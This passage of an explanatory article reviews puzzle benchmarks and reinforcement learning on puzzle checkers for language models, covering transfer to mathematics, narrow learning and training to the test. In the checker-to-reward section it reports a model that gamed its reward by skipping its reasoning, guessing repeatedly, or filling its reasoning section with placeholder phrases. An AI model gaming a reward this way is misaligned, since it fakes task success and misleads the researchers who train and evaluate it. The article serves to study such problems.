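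The exam does not show how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues were looking for weak spots. They kept an original question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four attempts, and if a failure would look absurd to people. Questions with images account for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with these than with text questions. Only 32 of the 544 questions are about applying rules to symbols, the category closest to Tower of Hanoi.

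The exam doesn't include any practical work either, so it can't show whether puzzle scores predict practical performance. It is relevant because a model's success on a hard task doesn't guarantee success on an easy one, though people tend to assume it does. A model that stacks 400 blocks correctly might still misread a line in a delivery list, and a practical plan often depends on many such easy steps.

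### Tower puzzles in people

Psychologists have faced the same question about human planning. Besides Tower of Hanoi, many use the Tower of London, which the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice introduced in 1982. It has three coloured balls and three pegs of different heights, which hold one, two and three balls. People's scores on the two puzzles correlate only moderately, although both appear to test the same ability.

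One reason may be that a person can learn a method for Tower of Hanoi and then follow it, whereas each Tower of London problem uses a new arrangement. The puzzles may also differ in how much they require memory and the ability to resist a move that looks right but isn't. A low score on either can therefore have several causes besides poor planning.

Psychologists also dispute how much such tests reveal about daily life. In 1991, Shallice and Paul Burgess described three patients with injuries to the front of the brain who did well on intelligence tests and many laboratory tests, but badly when running errands in a shopping street. Someone running errands has to set priorities and remember unfinished jobs without a reminder, whereas in a laboratory the examiner states the problem and says when to begin.

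The human results are a reason for caution about puzzle tests, but they don't transfer directly to models. A group of people usually varies less in general ability than a group of models from several generations, so correlations among people will tend to be lower. A test can also be hard for people and models for different reasons. The 11 people who took Haznitrama and colleagues' box-searching test mainly struggled to remember which boxes they had opened, and people scored about 98 per cent when they could see the history. The models always had the history, but several still scored close to zero on the harder picture version.

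People found the pattern grids easier as pictures than as text, while models found the text easier. Of the ten models, only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had trouble with broadly the same versions of the three tests as people did. For the other eight, how hard a version was for people was unrelated or inversely related to how hard it was for the model. So even if a tower puzzle reliably predicted how well people plan their days, researchers would need new evidence before using it to predict how well a model plans deliveries.

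## Whether training on puzzles improves other abilities

Scores on puzzles and on practical tasks can rise together even if neither ability improves the other. A more direct test is to train a model on puzzles and measure whether it improves at other tasks. Researchers have run many such experiments since early 2025, because the program that grades a puzzle test can also supply the rewards for reinforcement learning.

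### From a checker to a reward

In *Logic-RL*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a model on puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. In one puzzle, Zoey says that Oliver is not a knight, and Oliver says that he is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave. If Zoey were a knight, Oliver would be a knave, but then his statement would be true. So Zoey is a knave and Oliver is a knight.

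The training repeats four steps:

1. A program generates a puzzle.
2. The model writes several answers.
3. The checker scores each answer.
4. The training program adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

Nobody has to show the model how to solve the puzzle. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *SynLogic*, sampled 16 answers to each one and gave an answer 1 point if it was correct and in the right format, and 0 otherwise. Their training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each reward r with the others in its group:

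advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation.

If four of the 16 answers are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are right, or all wrong, the model has no difference to learn from, so the difficulty setting matters in training as well as in testing. Liu and colleagues dropped eight of their 35 puzzle types, including Minesweeper, when training their smaller model, because it never solved any of them.

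Training also requires a more reliable checker. Xie and colleagues found that, under their early rules, their model skipped the reasoning, guessed repeatedly, or filled the reasoning section with phrases such as "thinking process here". They tightened the rules until these tricks no longer earned rewards. A checker can also be too strict. *Enigmata* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) released 36 types of puzzle with checkers. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) later reported that two of those checkers accepted only one stored solution when others were valid, so a model trained with them would miss rewards for some correct answers.

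### How much puzzle training adds elsewhere

Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, for 3,600 steps on fewer than 5,000 knights and knaves puzzles with three to seven characters. Its average score on knights and knaves rose from 19 to 89 per cent. On puzzles with eight characters, more than in any training puzzle, its score rose from 1 to 67 per cent. Its score also rose by 125 per cent on the AIME, a mathematics competition, and by 38 per cent on the easier AMC. These are relative gains, so a rise from 4 to 9 per cent would count as 125 per cent.

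Xie and colleagues conclude that the model learned abstract problem-solving methods. But its answers also grew from about 500 tokens to 2,000, and longer reasoning could help with mathematics whatever the model had practised. They did not train a second model on something other than puzzles, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the puzzles from the effect of reinforcement learning in general. They found one training run in which answers got longer without getting better, and another in which answers got shorter and better. Length alone is evidently not enough, but the two runs also differed in settings and puzzle difficulty.

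Liu and colleagues trained the larger Qwen2.5-32B on 33,000 puzzles alone, and its AIME score rose from 4.5 to 19.6 per cent. Some of this gain has little to do with puzzles, because they started from a version of the model that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. Alibaba's version with that training scored 10.0 per cent.

The better experiment compared two training runs of equal length from the same starting model, one on mathematics and programming problems and the other on the same problems plus 17,000 puzzles.

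| Test | Mathematics and code | With puzzles added |
|---|---|---|
| BBEH (hard reasoning tasks) | 18.5% | 28.6% |
| KOR-Bench (puzzles with unfamiliar rules) | 58.6% | 65.0% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.2% | 57.5% |
| AIME 2024 | 34.5% | 35.8% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 39.5% | 40.7% |

Both models had the same amount of reinforcement learning, so extra training can't explain the differences. The two large gains are on puzzle-like tests, and Liu and colleagues took some of their puzzle types from these tests. They checked that no test problem appeared in the training data, but the model had still been trained on similar tasks. The other gains are small. The model made eight attempts at each AIME question, so the 1.3-point gain there is about three more correct answers out of 240.

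Even so, the second model did no worse at mathematics and code, although puzzles made up more than a quarter of its training problems. In a similar test with a 7B model, puzzles replaced about half of the mathematics problems and the mathematics scores stayed about the same. This is some evidence that puzzle training transfers to mathematics, unless the replaced problems would have added little anyway. Liu and colleagues also report that the mixed model was ahead when both models had seen the same number of mathematics problems, but by then it had trained for about twice as many steps.

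Chen and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-32B to imitate correct solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, half of which were to mathematics problems. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on puzzles and old AIME questions. The model's AIME 2024 score rose from 16.6 to 62.0 per cent in the first stage, then fell to 60.6 per cent in the second. They report that the puzzles brought no wider benefit to a model of this size.

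Chen and colleagues then added 20,000 puzzles to the training of a much larger model, ByteDance's Seed1.5-Thinking, and left the rest of the data unchanged. The version trained with puzzles scored 0.8 points higher on the 2024 AIME, 1.9 on the 2025 AIME, 0.4 on a harder mathematics test and 0.8 on GPQA Diamond. They call this almost a "free lunch". The comparison is good because both versions started from the same model and trained for about the same number of steps. But the largest gain is little more than half a question on a 30-question exam. If the puzzles had no effect and the four tests were independent, all four scores would still rise one time in sixteen.

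Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) found the largest changes outside the practised tasks, using *REASONING GYM*, a library of more than 100 problem generators. They trained separate copies of Qwen2.5 3B on different categories of problem and tested each copy on categories it had not practised.

| Tested on | Before training | After training on games | After training on another category |
|---|---|---|---|
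| Algebra | 23.8% | 45.6% | 52.9% (algorithms) |
| Cognition (such as pattern recognition) | 11.6% | 24.7% | 24.9% (logic) |
| Graphs | 19.8% | 22.5% | 28.9% (logic) |
| Geometry | 0.8% | 6.8% | 23.2% (algorithms) |
| ARC (abstract grid puzzles) | 6.5% | 4.3% | 4.2% (algebra) |

No copy of the model was trained on something unrelated to reasoning, but the copies trained on different kinds of puzzles can partly serve as controls for each other. On cognition tasks, training on games and training on logic helped equally, and on algebra, training on games brought three quarters of the gain that training on algorithms did. A general effect, such as writing longer working or learning to present an answer properly, would explain this. Stojanovski and colleagues attribute part of the early rise in rewards to learning the format. But on geometry and graphs, the gain depended heavily on what the model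 had practised, so something more specific must have carried over.

Training on games raised the algebra score by 21.8 points. In a separate experiment, it raised the score on a game left out of training by only 3.3 points, from zero. If the model had become better at algebra by becoming good at games, it should have done better at the new game.

Stojanovski and colleagues also tested models on MATH, a standard set of competition problems. Qwen gained 9.7 points, while Llama 3.2, a Meta model of the same size, gained 1.1, which is about the margin of error. These models had been trained on algebra, arithmetic and geometry, so any transfer was from one kind of mathematics to another. The difference in gains suggests that the benefit depends heavily on the starting model. Most of the other experiments also used Qwen2.5, so their results may not hold for other models.

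### More kinds of puzzle

In 2026, researchers began to generate new types of puzzle automatically. *Scaling the Scaling Logic* used AI agents to turn 400 types into 953. When it expanded Enigmata's puzzles in a similar way and kept the amount of data fixed, training on the expanded version raised scores by 3.0 points on the 2025 AIME and 5.5 on BBH, an older set of reasoning tasks.

Other comparisons used equal numbers of training steps or tokens, so longer training doesn't explain the advantage. But all of these comparisons were between one collection of puzzles and another. They suggest that variety helps, but don't show how much puzzles add to mathematics and code.

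*ReSyn* (2026) also found that adding more kinds of puzzle was particularly effective. It reports relative gains of 14 per cent on BBH and 27 per cent on BBEH. BBEH scores are often low, and a relative gain of 27 per cent would raise a score of 15 per cent to only 19 per cent.

### Narrow learning

Neither SynLogic nor Enigmata includes blocks world or Tower of Hanoi. Other researchers have trained models directly on blocks world, and the models learn it very easily. Wizwand's leaderboard *Planning Accuracy on Blocksworld (test)* lists results from May 2026 for PT-SFT, a form of supervised fine-tuning (training on example solutions). A Mistral model scored 97 per cent with PT-SFT, compared with 57 per cent with only a few examples in the prompt. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS, the figures were 93 and 9 per cent.

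PT-SFT helped much less with mathematics and programming. *HyperGuide* (2026), which uses PT-SFT as a baseline, reports that PT-SFT scored within 4.1 points of prompting with examples on MATH-500 and LiveCodeBench. A gain of 40 or 80 points on blocks world is therefore a poor guide to how much the method helps in other subjects.

*A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) reports an even higher score of 99.2 per cent on unseen problems with three to five blocks, like the training problems and the original PlanBench set. A developer could therefore get a near-perfect score on that set with a modest amount of training.

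*Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* used the same four puzzles as the Apple study. Its researchers trained T5, an older model with only 60 million parameters (adjustable numbers), to predict the next position in the shortest solutions to puzzles of sizes 1 to 7. The table shows the model's scores on unseen puzzles.

| Puzzle | Sizes 1 to 7 | Sizes 8 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
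| Blocks world | 97.3% | 81.0% |
| Tower of Hanoi | 11.1% | 0% |
| Checker Jumping | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| River Crossing | 0% | 0% |

The scores on the last three puzzles are low, and even so they overstate the model's ability. The only Tower of Hanoi puzzle it solved, out of nine in the test, had a single disk and took one move. The only Checker Jumping puzzles it solved were already complete at the start.

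The researchers explain the difference mainly by how much the model has to check before each move. In blocks world, it needs to look only at the tops of the stacks, but in River Crossing it has to compare everyone on both banks. They also cite the length of the solutions, but that can't explain the zero score in River Crossing, because its puzzles of sizes 1 to 7 take about 3.5 moves on average, fewer than the 5.9 in blocks world. A score of exactly zero on such short puzzles might also come from how the researchers recorded the positions, since their dataset stores the boat's location separately from the lists of people.

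The model was also trained on River Crossing, so its score of zero shows a failure to learn the puzzle rather than a failure to transfer. Still, its 97 per cent on blocks world did not indicate that this kind of model and training could handle other puzzles.

### Failing the easiest puzzle

A model can also have gaps in its ability to solve the puzzle it was trained on. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, Aatish Bhatia (2026) trained a small GPT model on the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. The model learned from a million solutions generated by a conventional program, each starting from a random board.

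Bhatia then tested it on 3,000 new random boards. It solved 2,998 of them, nearly always with exactly the moves the program would have made. The puzzle has more than ten trillion possible boards, so the model can't have memorised the answers. But when he gave it a board one move from completion, it made a few other moves and then tried to move a tile that couldn't move. It failed in the same way on a board that was already solved. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97 per cent.

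Bhatia explains that random boards are almost always well scrambled. Only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so the million training boards probably included none. Every training solution passes through a position one move from the goal, but only after a long series of other moves. The model had apparently learned to finish a long solution without learning to identify a board that was nearly solved.

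Testing on more random boards would rarely have revealed this gap, because the test boards came from the same source as the training boards. Blocks world problems can have the same weakness. A model trained on random problems with 100 blocks might fail when only one block is out of place.

### Imitation and reinforcement

Differences in training method may account for some of the disagreement. The studies that found narrow learning mostly trained models to imitate solutions, while those that found wider gains relied on reinforcement learning. *CARL* (2026) found reinforcement learning more effective than imitation for planning and suggests two reasons. The example solutions that models imitate usually contain only the final plan, without the reasoning behind it. They also give one plan where several would work, so a model may memorise that plan instead of learning how to find one.

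Xie and colleagues tested for memorisation by making small changes to puzzles from the training set, such as replacing one character's statement. Their measure is

memorisation = accuracy on the original puzzles × share of the solved puzzles that the model fails after the change.

A model that solves 90 per cent of the original puzzles and then fails a fifth of those when they are changed would have a memorisation score of 0.18. Training by imitation raised this score quickly but improved accuracy on new puzzles only slightly. Reinforcement learning improved accuracy on new puzzles much more and hardly increased the memorisation score.

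The training method isn't the whole explanation, though. Chen and colleagues' model learned by imitation, as T5 and Bhatia's model did, yet its AIME score rose by 45 points. It was far larger than those two tiny models, and it copied full written reasoning, including solutions to mathematics problems, while they learned only from moves or positions.

### Training to the test

A test with unlimited problems also offers unlimited practice, and the results from Chen and colleagues show how much practice can change a ranking.

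| Model | Enigmata puzzles | KOR-Bench | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 54.9% | 69.9% | 74.3% |
| OpenAI o3-mini (high setting) | 59.9% | 69.6% | 87.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B before training | 12.6% | 54.7% | 16.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B after training | 62.6% | 65.0% | 60.6% |

The small Qwen model beat both OpenAI models on the puzzles it had been trained on, but it still scored lower than they did on KOR-Bench, which was not part of its training, and on the AIME. A comparison based only on the training puzzles would wrongly rank it as the best reasoner of the three.

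Chen and colleagues disclose the training, so readers can allow for it. Companies often don't disclose theirs, and puzzle generators are now commonly used for training. Reasoning Gym's project page lists NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super as a user of the library. *Multilingual Reasoning Gym* (2026), a version from Apple, says that unlimited problems with adjustable difficulty are desirable for reinforcement learning. The same properties make these problems attractive for testing.

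Researchers use Enigmata problems for both testing and training. *SAT-RL* (2026) uses 1,901 of them as a test, while *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* uses more than 161,000 for training and another 998 for testing. The training and test problems in the second study are different, but they belong to the same 35 types. A high score on that test therefore shows that the training worked on those types, but not how the model would do on a type it had never practised.

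### Leaving out whole families of puzzles

A stricter test leaves entire types, or families, of puzzle out of the training. A model trained on Sudoku, for example, would be tested on a puzzle with different rules instead of a new Sudoku grid. Stojanovski and colleagues did this within each category and found gains of 11.7 points in algebra and 7.4 in algorithms, but only 2.0 in cognition and 3.3 in games. Each test had 50 problems, so the 2.0-point gain amounts to one problem.

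Researchers have to choose the puzzle families carefully. Enigmata counts the Game of 24 and Countdown as separate puzzles, although in both the player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. It also separates the eight puzzle from the 15 puzzle, which is the same game on a larger board. A model that had practised one puzzle from either pair would have a large advantage on the other. Renaming the pieces wouldn't solve the problem, since models can recognise a familiar puzzle from its rules.

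Puzzle families held out for testing must also stay out of every stage of training. Chen and colleagues removed Countdown, Minesweeper and a puzzle called Light Up from the imitation stage, but the model still practised them during reinforcement learning. The experiment therefore tested whether the model could learn these puzzles without examples to copy. It failed to learn Light Up with one of the two training schedules.

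A researcher who controls the training can do all this and can also train a second model for the same number of steps on other material, as Liu and colleagues did. Outsiders usually can't tell which puzzle families a company's finished model was trained on. They can write new families and keep the generators private, but writing them by hand is slow, and a family becomes much less useful as a test once its generator is public. AI agents can now produce hundreds of families, which makes new tests easier to create. But developers can use the same agents to produce training puzzles, so even a private family may resemble something a model has been trained on.
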